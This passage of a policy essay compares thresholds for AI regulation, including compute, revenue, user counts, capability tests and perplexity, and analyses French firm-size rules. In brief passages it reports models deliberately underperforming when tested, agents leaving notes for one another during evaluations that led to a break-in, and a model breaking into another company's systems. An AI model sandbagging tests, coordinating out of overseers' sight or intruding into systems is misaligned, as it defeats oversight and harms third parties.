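| Largest training run | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Total revenue | $150 million | $600 million | $80 billion |
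| AI revenue | $150 million | $600 million | $40 million |
| Yearly AI research and development | $1.4 billion | $400 million | $700 million |

Applied to these figures, the rules give the following results:

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP, as in the EU | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Total revenue above $500 million, with no compute test | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
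| Total revenue above $100 billion, with no compute test | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| SB 53 after the July 2025 amendment (10^26 operations and $100 million) | Full duties | Exempt | Full duties |
| SB 53 as enacted (10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million) | Light duties | Exempt | Full duties |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered through spending | Covered through AI revenue | Exempt |

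Alder has the largest model and spends the most on research, yet a threshold based only on revenue exempts it. The final version of California's law requires it to report incidents but not to publish a safety framework. This is the most troubling result in the table if the law is meant to prevent catastrophes, but it is what the legislature intended if the aim is to protect companies that don't yet earn much.

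Whether Anthropic's framework covers Cedar depends on what counts as AI revenue, which the framework's scope provisions do not define. Suppose customers make 1% of their purchases through Cedar's AI shopping assistant. If those purchases count, Cedar has at least $800 million in AI revenue and is covered. If only the $40 million it earns from licensing its model counts, Cedar is exempt, although its model took four times as much compute as Birch's. A test of gross revenue would prevent Cedar from using this ambiguity to argue that it is exempt, and Cedar can afford to comply.

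The rules also differ in what a company would have to give up to be exempt. Birch would need to lose a sixth of its sales to fall to $500 million, which no sensible company would do to save $10 million in compliance costs. A company heading for $503 million might delay a contract until January to stay exempt. Under a spending threshold, a laboratory planning to spend $1.02 billion could escape by cutting $20 million of research, some of which might be safety research. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause makes this harder because it counts both last year's spending and this year's plans, so the laboratory would have to stay at or below $1 billion in one calendar year and plan to do so again in the next.

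### Counting users

User numbers measure reach, which neither sales nor research spending captures well. A free product can have a huge audience and little revenue. The main example is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines. Its heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. These services must assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits, share data with researchers and pay a yearly fee to the European Commission (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

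Companies have gone to court over how to count their users. Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own goods alongside those of other merchants, and only the other merchants' sales make it a "platform" under the law. The European Commission counted more than 83 million monthly users, well above the threshold. Zalando claimed about 30 million, well below it, which it worked out from the merchants' share of the value of sales.

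The EU's General Court sided with the Commission in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen information from other merchants, so the Commission could treat all 83 million as having seen it. For some products, Zalando and the merchants shared a page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Under the ruling, a company with poor records risks having all its users counted. The ruling also gives companies a reason to design their services to separate the users who count from those who don't.

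Zalando complained that the lack of a common counting method leads to "an incoherent, inconsistent application of the law", as heise online's *Classification as VLOP* reported. Zalando and Amazon both lost in the General Court, and their appeals to the Court of Justice were still pending in October 2026. That month the General Court rejected a challenge by Stripchat, a pornography site, even though the Commission had already withdrawn the site's designation. The arguments in that case included legal certainty and equal treatment, according to InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026).

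The Commission applied the threshold to a leading AI product on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The count was hard to dispute, because OpenAI's own figure for ChatGPT search was about 159.1 million average monthly users, three and a half times the threshold (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

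It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that search users are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience and the chatbot can answer many questions without searching the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering retrieval but not chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even if it does not, they argue, the assessment should examine how the underlying model selects and ranks information. The Commission will have to settle the question through its supervision.

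A user threshold suits harms that grow with the audience, such as illegal content or damage to children's mental health. It works much less well for catastrophic risks, because one person could misuse a model to build a weapon, and a laboratory that runs a dangerous model only for its own research has no outside users. Users are also hard to count when a developer sells access to other companies, whose customers may never know which model they are using.

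The EU AI Act partly deals with this by treating reach as supporting evidence. Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, according to a passage cited in the California committee's September analysis. The criteria include the size of the training data, benchmark results, and having at least 10,000 registered business users. The Commission can therefore consider a model's popularity when its training compute falls below 10^25 FLOP.

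## The case for capability thresholds

A capability threshold gives the same duties to any two models that can do the same things, regardless of what each cost to train. Supporters think this is fairer than a compute threshold, and safer because a model's danger comes from its abilities. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 essay from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues that compute thresholds treat equally capable models differently because developers can reach the same ability in very different ways.

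Developers can distill a large model into a smaller one, or shrink a finished model by storing its parameters less precisely (quantization) or removing the least useful ones (pruning). The resulting model keeps much of the original's ability. Using more compute at inference can also make a model more capable. Even within training, the ability gained from a given amount of compute depends on the method, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out.

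In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though a reply there notes that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. California requires no transparency report for a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, however capable it is, while a less efficient competitor could have to publish one for a weaker model.

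The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define frontier models. CAISI would consult companies, base the definition on abilities relevant to mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and update it regularly. The agency would have to make the difficult choices about tests and scores. Consultation might also favour the largest developers, which have the most test results to show and the most staff to send. A bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives would instead write California's figures into federal law.

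### The most advanced models or the most dangerous ones

The EU's AI Act already uses a definition based on capability. Its underlying test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", judged by comparison with the most advanced models. The Center for Data Innovation cites this as a definition that can keep up with the technology.

However, comparing a model with the leaders does not measure how dangerous it is. Suppose the best model scores 90 on a test of hacking skill, and the law covers every model within ten points of it. A model that scores 85 is covered. A year later the best model scores 110, so the law no longer covers the model that scores 85, although it can do everything it could before. That model is still dangerous if a score of 85 is enough to help an amateur shut down a hospital's computers.

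A fixed score of 85 would avoid this, but the number of covered models would grow as more companies reached it. The think tank wants a definition that rests on dangerous abilities and also keeps the category small. A definition can do both only while few companies can build dangerous models. Once many can, lawmakers must either regulate them all or leave some dangerous models unregulated.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised state officials to state the outcome they want first, then choose a threshold to fit it. It also recommended having a way to replace the measure itself, as well as its value, when the measure stops working.

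### Running a capability threshold

An agency worried about cyberattacks has to begin with a narrower description of the risk, such as a model that lets someone with no training break into a company's network. "Cyber capability" would be too broad, because the ability to find flaws in software also helps people repair them.

The agency then needs tests that simulate the real attack, since it cannot let a model attack real companies. It might build 100 practice networks and count how many the model breaks into. It would have to keep most of them secret, because training on the solutions would inflate a model's score. The networks must also be realistic, or the score will be a poor measure of the model's ability to break into real ones.

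Next comes the passing score. If the agency sets it at 50 networks out of 100, chance will decide some cases near the line. A model that on average breaks into 45% of such networks has a standard error of about 5 percentage points on a test of this size:

√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05

Such a model would reach 50 successes by luck about 18% of the time, if success on one network is independent of success on another. With 400 networks and the same 50% threshold, the chance falls to about 2.5%. But the agency would have to build four times as many networks, and someone would have to pay to run the model on them.

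The developer could run the tests itself, which is quick and keeps the model secure, but it has an interest in a low score. An agency or an outside laboratory has less of one, though it needs staff who understand both hacking and AI, and access to an unreleased model. A test just before public release comes too late to cover risks from the developer's own use of the model, so the agency might also require one as soon as training ends.

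Finally, the agency needs a rule for when to retest upgraded models. A model that breaks into 40 networks in March might break into 60 in June after more fine-tuning or with better software tools. Retesting after every change would be very expensive, but if only large changes require a new test, a developer could divide a large upgrade into ten small ones. The agency could prevent that by adding up the changes since the last test, or by requiring a test every six months.

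### The American benchmark process

The United States adopted part of this approach in Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June 2026. The order set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, officials are to develop benchmarking criteria for identifying "covered frontier models" that may carry heightened cybersecurity risks. The order includes no compute figure for deciding which models qualify, and it expressly creates no licensing requirement.

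By late June, the government had published none of the procedures, standards or definitions. The Information reported that in early November the government was still refusing to release information about the framework. A company planning a model therefore has no published score to compare the model with.

Anthropic showed the government its Fable 5 model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. On 12 June, the Commerce Department nevertheless imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, citing reports that users could override Fable's safeguards. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not distinguish them from American users, so it disabled access worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. That month the administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small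 group of approved organisations.

Both interventions responded to what the models could do, but neither is evidence that the benchmark process works, because the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the review can be when the government can use those powers against a company that has already cooperated.

A secret threshold has one advantage, that companies can't deliberately stop just below it, but they also can't plan for it. Anthropic could survive losing its best models for 18 days, while a startup with one product might lose its customers.

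### Reasons to score low

Developers have a lot of influence over how well their models do on a test. Evaluators call the effort to draw out everything a model can do "elicitation". It includes writing better instructions, supplying software tools, fine-tuning the model for the task, and allowing many attempts. Suppose a model breaks into a given practice network on 5% of attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

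1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The same model could therefore score about 5 or about 64 out of 100, depending on how many attempts the rules allow. A developer that wants to stay below 50 has no reason to suggest 20 attempts, even though an attacker would have good reason to make that many. A law would need to specify how much effort the tester must make. Even then, users may later find methods that the tester missed.

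A developer could also run several tests and report only the lowest score. A model with a true success rate of 55% scores below 50% on about 13% of tests with 100 fresh networks. If its developer runs five such tests and reports only the worst result, the reported score has about a 51% chance of being below 50%. Requiring developers to register each test in advance and report every result would prevent this. A model may also deliberately underperform if it recognises that it is being tested.

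The law should encourage some ways of scoring low. A developer might leave detailed virology papers out of the training data so that its model is less able to help make viruses more dangerous. If the score falls because the ability is missing, the public is safer and the company has earned its exemption. Under a compute threshold, by contrast, a company that trains a smaller model gives up useful abilities along with dangerous ones. This advantage of capability thresholds is smaller for cyberattacks, because the skills a model needs for them overlap with those for ordinary programming, which customers pay for.

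Testing costs are a more serious problem for small companies, which must pay even to learn that they are exempt, and pay again whenever an upgrade needs a new evaluation. At the earlier hypothetical price of $500,000 per evaluation, a company with $20 million in annual sales that had to evaluate four upgrades a year would pay $2 million, a tenth of its revenue.

The government could pay for the tests, or it could first filter models by compute and test only those above a set level. Public funding would help small companies most. The compute filter would also spare them, but it would miss small, efficient models, which are the main reason for wanting a capability threshold.

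### Perplexity as a shared measure

A cheap general measure of ability would avoid many of these problems, and in November 2026 OpenAI suggested one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity. A week later, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wanted laboratories to agree on a series of limits and to have safeguards in place before passing each one. These would be agreements among companies rather than laws, but a legislature that chose the same measure would face the same difficulties.

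Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens, with p₁ to p_N as those probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. At a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Log-perplexity is the loss used in scaling laws. Developers usually measure it on the pre-trained model, and once they have the text, the test takes very little compute.

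Pachocki's main argument is that better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities, so perplexity can warn of abilities nobody has thought to test for. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Perplexity would also reflect improvements in pre-training algorithms, which a compute threshold misses.

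Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. The difference is large in figures that Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported. They pair OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

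| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. The scores come from Anthropic's internal index, but OpenAI's own data show a similar pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although OpenAI built them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training.

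Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss gets worse but the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text with a Z is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick at once, but to catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to recover abilities its developer had hidden.

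Even honest developers would have trouble comparing their numbers. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120, the one that splits it into 120 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token and the one that splits it into 160 has a loss of 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. Results could also differ because developers use different texts, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily supply a common set.

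Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pre-training alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A developer could obey the cap and still end up with a model that is more capable and less safe.

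Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval, 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading closed models, a perplexity cap could cut the pace of progress by at most about half. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if a cap leads companies to concentrate on other methods.

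Larsen and colleagues would still accept a perplexity limit as a start, since companies could amend it as they found loopholes. Kaplan wants to track loss along with a model's general capability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much it speeds up AI research. Measuring general capability would catch o3, but a general score does not measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon, so a law aimed at that danger would still need specialised tests. Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside the laboratories to check the results. A company with thousands of employees could accommodate them much more easily than one with 50.

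## The case that thresholds hurt startups and distort growth

Critics who say AI thresholds hurt startups often mean different things. Some think lawmakers are setting the threshold so low that it catches startups. Others object to any exemption based on size, because a growing company eventually loses it. Still others suspect that large developers support regulation because their rivals will struggle to afford to comply. Each complaint has a different remedy, and fixing one problem can make another worse.

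### The 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of a disaster on the scale set in California's law. The bill would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

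David Sacks objected the next day to the bill's 10^25 FLOP threshold. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation, Sacks argued that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms and independent developers, according to EconoTimes.

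His argument depends on how costs change over time. Better chips will make a training run at 10^25 FLOP cheaper, but the salaries of evaluators and security staff won't fall with chip prices. A fixed compute threshold would therefore cover smaller and smaller companies without making compliance any cheaper for them.

That holds only if compute alone decides whom the bill covers. Anthropic's June framework also required more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. The company says the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" that framework, according to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz,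 2026). Both descriptions suggest that the financial conditions remain, but neither confirms it, and Cimino added that the draft omits some things Anthropic would like to see in law. The reports of Sacks's objections don't mention financial conditions.

A startup with $40 million in AI sales and $150 million in research spending is exempt if the conditions remain, however large its model. If Anthropic dropped them, the startup would have the full duties once it passed 10^25 FLOP.

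Even with the conditions, the bill would cover some companies that state laws do not, such as Birch, the hypothetical software company with $600 million in AI revenue. Compliance costs of $10 million would take 1.7% of that revenue. Sacks has a fair point about companies like Birch, though they are well past the startup stage. A startup with $50 million in annual sales that doubled every year would pass $500 million in the fourth year of growth, when its sales would reach $800 million.

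Cimino's statement also defended the draft's "risk thresholds", but he meant the casualty and damage figures. Anthropic explains its reasoning on compute in the June framework, where it bases the scope on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model needs, and uses revenue and spending to identify very large developers. On this reasoning, the compute figure can be low because the financial conditions protect startups.

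Sacks compares the threshold with leading models, which take about 10^27 FLOP to train. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt startups' models, but also these models from one of the industry's richest developers.

Safety advocates have criticized the draft as too weak. Evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If Bullock is right, the audits would barely improve safety, but they would also be cheap for small developers.

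### Losing an exemption by growing

A higher threshold does not satisfy people who object to size exemptions in principle. *More on SB 53*, an essay published in the Out of Control newsletter before California passed the law, argues, for example, that the market is distorted when companies doing the same thing face different costs. It adds that a sudden increase in obligations at $500 million in revenue can discourage growth and leave the largest companies with fewer challengers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a similar worry, that companies might stay just below 10^26 FLOP or arrange their business to keep revenue under the threshold.

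The size of the revenue cliff depends on profit margins. Suppose a company keeps a share m of each extra dollar of sales as profit, and crossing the threshold costs F a year. If it looks only at this year's profit, it gains by crossing only when its sales above the threshold exceed

F ÷ m.

If the compliance cost F is $10 million and the profit margin m is 40%, F/m is $25 million, so a company would earn more at $500 million in sales than anywhere between $500 million and $525 million. A company growing by 50% a year would pass through that range in about six weeks. One growing by 2% a year would take about two and a half years, and might well decide to wait. If compliance cost $100 million, the range would extend to $750 million, and even the fast-growing company would need a year to pass through it.

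Based on these figures, a cliff would probably affect mainly slow-growing companies, unless the duties became much more expensive. Fast-growing AI startups have little to gain by staying below the threshold, since they would give up years of later profit to save one year's compliance costs.

*More on SB 53* also considers large companies outside the AI industry. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, and any of them that trained a model above California's compute threshold would take on the full duties. By the essay's reading of the law, a company that licenses and customises another developer's model avoids those duties. The essay predicts that nearly all of these companies will license models anyway, because building one is expensive and difficult. But any company that the law discouraged from building its own model would probably become a customer of an existing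 developer.

A large company might also pay a small, exempt laboratory to train a model for it. Counting the revenue of companies under common control would not prevent this, because the two would be linked only by a contract. However, California's definition includes anyone who "initiated the training" of a model, which might cover the large company.

The essay's other objection is that exempting a small company with a powerful model makes little sense if the law exists to prevent catastrophes, because a model's risks don't depend on its developer's sales. California's legislators partly accepted this, finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. A startup that relies on the exemption therefore can't be sure of keeping it.

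Removing the threshold could mean imposing the same duties on every developer or on none. *More on SB 53* leans towards none, since it considers the risks small and the law's costs greater than its benefits for companies of all sizes. Someone who takes the risks seriously could use the same argument against the threshold to extend the duties to startups. The essay acknowledges a practical case for the exemption, which may prevent compliance costs from protecting incumbents and encourage new companies to attempt large training runs.

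### Whether large developers want rules that hurt rivals

Some economists have long suspected that companies welcome regulation for selfish reasons. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the best-known version of this view, argues that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Governments can pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, restrict substitute products and fix prices, all of which can help established firms. A few firms that each stand to gain a lot will organise and lobby. Their customers may lose more in total, but each loses too little to study the issue.

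Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where railway hauls were long, so trucks competed less with railways. He also thought small firms could get more from politics than their market share would suggest, citing oil-import quotas that favoured small refiners. By that logic, startups and their investors may also win exemptions through lobbying.

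A large AI developer could benefit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule also drives enough of its rivals' customers to it. Suppose the developer pays $10 million a year to comply and earns a 40% margin on extra sales. It comes out ahead if it wins more than $25 million a year in sales from weakened rivals, which is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. But if five large developers shared the gains equally, their rivals would have to lose more than $125 million a year in sales for all five to profit.

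Such a developer would gain less from burdening a startup with $20 million in sales than from burdening a challenger with $600 million, so its support for a startup exemption does not disprove the theory. Whether the threshold covers its nearest challengers is better evidence.

A company's public support for a law is weak evidence for or against Stigler's theory. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The law would therefore cost those companies little extra, while a challenger without those practices would have to develop them. Stigler's theory predicts this pattern, but it would also arise if lawmakers had simply copied good practice.

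Better evidence would be a company supporting duties whose cost fell mostly on its rivals while opposing equally useful ones that fell mainly on itself. Lobbying for expensive requirements with little safety value would also count, as would internal documents describing a rule as a way to hold back competitors. After a law took effect, researchers could check whether medium-sized developers above the threshold lost customers faster than similar exempt companies.

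Public evidence so far gives only limited support to the idea that large developers are targeting smaller rivals. An earlier Anthropic proposal set its revenue threshold at around $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The June 2026 figure is $500 million and counts only AI revenue, so it exempts more potential challengers. The largest developers also disagree with one another. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

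There is more evidence that the industry as a whole gets rules it can accept. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of laws and proposals up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while modest ones that matched industry practice had passed. Illinois' audit law, which followed in July, is a partial exception. Hashim sees Anthropic's business interests behind its draft bill. But the provisions he criticises would make regulation lighter for every developer, whereas a company trying to burden its rivals would probably ask for strict, expensive audits.

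Smaller companies also worry about rules that do not apply to them. In August 2026, the White House discussed its voluntary review of frontier models with a handful of leading companies and kept the framework private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This spares their developers a review of up to 30 days, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval. If customers do, the exemption could cost a developer more in lost sales than it saves in compliance.

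### Regulating use instead of development

Some investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, want the law to regulate how people use AI and leave its development largely alone. Under this approach, a bank that used a model to discriminate against loan applicants would break the law no matter who trained the model. Developers would have no training threshold to avoid, and large developers could not use the compliance costs of development rules to hold back their rivals.

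Sacks prefers product liability to government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability makes a company pay when a defective product causes harm, but it doesn't require a small developer to prepare safety reports before anything goes wrong. Stricter European liability rules start on 9 December 2026.

Liability in effect exempts smaller companies from some of the damages they might owe, however, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer with $200 million in assets has a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected harm is $1 million, but the developer's expected payment is at most $200,000. It therefore has too little reason to spend money on safety. A company with $50 billion in assets would face the full $1 million. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but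 premiums would bring back some of the costs that liability was supposed to spare small developers.

Rules on how AI is used can also shift compliance costs from a few developers to thousands of hospitals, employers and software firms. Many of these are small, and legislators may end up exempting those below a certain size, which would create another threshold where obligations rise sharply.

Some serious accidents happen before a customer uses a model. Nolan describes how agents working with an unreleased OpenAI model began leaving notes for one another during security evaluations, which led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A Meta model also broke into another company's systems during a test. Rules for customers would not have applied to either case, though the victims might have sued. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose in their Carnegie Endowment paper to keep some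 rules on use, but only in a smaller role.

### Competing remedies and their predictions

Each complaint predicts something that researchers could look for:

| Complaint | Proposed remedy | Problem with the remedy | What the complaint predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is too low | Raise it | It exempts more capable models, and growing companies still face a cliff | Many of the companies above the threshold are small, and their number rises as compute gets cheaper |
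| Size exemptions penalise growth | Remove the threshold | Startups pay the full cost, unless lawmakers drop the duties for everyone | Too many companies sit just below the threshold, and too few just above it |
| Large developers use rules against rivals | Regulate use | Costs move to the businesses that use AI, and accidents during development receive less attention | Medium-sized developers above the threshold lose market share after the rules start |

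A high threshold would also limit the harm that large developers could do to rivals through regulation more than universal duties would, because most rivals would be exempt.

The prediction about growth is hard to test on AI companies. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers about five to eight of them, too few to distinguish deliberate avoidance from chance. Older thresholds that apply to thousands of firms, such as France's rules for companies with 50 or more employees, provide a much better test.

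## Do firms stay small to avoid rules?

French firms take on many duties when they reach 50 employees. In the years economists have studied, before a 2019 reform softened the threshold, a firm of that size had to hold elections for a works council, which represents staff, and fund it. It also needed a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, and dismissing ten or more people at once became more expensive. Tax records from the period contain far more firms with 49 employees than with 50, though many of the firms in that spike had more employees than their tax returns showed. Politicians and economists have long cited the spike as evidence that the rules hold firms back.

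### A model of the French threshold

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garricano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) gives the best-known estimate of what the rules cost. It builds on a theory in which people differ in managerial ability and better managers run larger firms. A manager of ability α with n employees produces αf(n). Each extra employee raises output by less than the one before, because a manager has limited time and attention.

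If w is a worker's yearly wage, the firm's profit is

αf(n) − wn, with up to 49 employees

αf(n) − τwn − F, with 50 or more.

Here F is a fixed cost of the rules, and τ is a multiplier on the cost of labour. If τ is 1.02, the rules cost as much as a 2% tax on wages. Once a firm crosses the threshold, the tax applies to all its employees, including the first 49, so the threshold is a notch.

As with AI developers near a compute threshold, managers whose ideal firm is only slightly too large stop at 49, and the rest cross. The marginal manager, with ability α_r, earns the same either way:

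α_r f(49) − 49w = α_r f(n_r) − τwn_r − F

The left side is the profit from stopping at 49. The right side is the profit from crossing and growing to n_r, the best size for this manager once the rules apply. The model then sorts everyone into four groups, from the lowest ability to the highest:

- workers, who earn more as employees than they would by running a firm;
- managers of small firms, whose ideal size is 49 or fewer;
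- constrained managers, who would like to employ more than 49 people but stop there;
- managers of regulated firms, who cross the threshold, pay the extra costs and hire fewer people than they would without the tax.

The rules also affect firms far below the threshold. Constrained and regulated firms hire fewer people, which pushes wages down, so small firms can afford to hire more.

### How the size distribution reveals the cost

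In most countries firm sizes follow a power law, meaning that the number of firms with n employees is roughly proportional to n^(−β). This makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In the French data β is about 1.8, so there are about 29% as many firms at any given size as at half that size.

The rules should create a bulge in this line at 49, where constrained managers keep their firms. There should be a gap just above 49, because any manager who crosses the threshold goes straight to n_r or beyond. After the gap, the line should resume lower down with the same slope, because regulated firms are smaller than they would otherwise be.

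Bunching estimation uses the bulge to work out how far firms moved. In the simplest version, researchers divide the number of extra firms at the threshold by the number they would normally expect at each size just above it. If they would expect 100 firms at each size and find 900 extra firms at 49, the extra firms came from about nine sizes. For the firm that moved furthest, called the marginal firm, the profit given up by not growing equals the cost of the rules.

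The downward shift shows what kind of cost it is. A fixed cost gives a firm no reason to hire fewer people once it has crossed, so it would produce a bulge and a gap but no shift. A cost per employee multiplies the number of firms at every size beyond the gap by

T = τ^(−(β − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)),

where θ measures how slowly the gains from extra employees diminish. Garicano and colleagues take a θ of 0.8 from earlier research. With β at 1.8 and τ at 1.023, T is about 0.91, which means about 9% fewer firms at each size than the line below the threshold would predict.

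The real data don't fit the model exactly. The bulge begins at around 46 employees, and some firms have between 50 and 58. Garicano and colleagues partly attribute this to measurement error, because different French laws count employees differently. A growing firm may also spend a year or two in the gap because hiring many people at once is expensive.

### A 2.3% tax on labour

Garicano and colleagues used tax records from 1995 to 2007, covering about 2.2 million firms a year. Their main estimate uses manufacturing firms with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000. They found that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and that a manager who is indifferent between staying below the threshold and crossing it would employ about 59 people after crossing.

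The fixed cost is negative, at about −0.94 of a worker's yearly wage, possibly because the information firms collect for the government also helps them manage their staff. Crossing the threshold still costs money overall. At 50 employees, the tax is 1.15 yearly wages, and subtracting 0.94 leaves a cost of about 0.21.

With these estimates, the model shows how a modest cost can have a large effect on hiring. Without the rules, and at the same wage, the marginal manager would employ about 66 people and earn a profit of about 16.6 yearly wages. With the rules, the profit is about 16.1 yearly wages whether the firm stops at 49 employees or grows to 59. The rules therefore reduce this manager's profit by only about 3%, but can lead the manager to employ 17 fewer people. The loss is small because profit changes little when a firm is close to its most profitable size.

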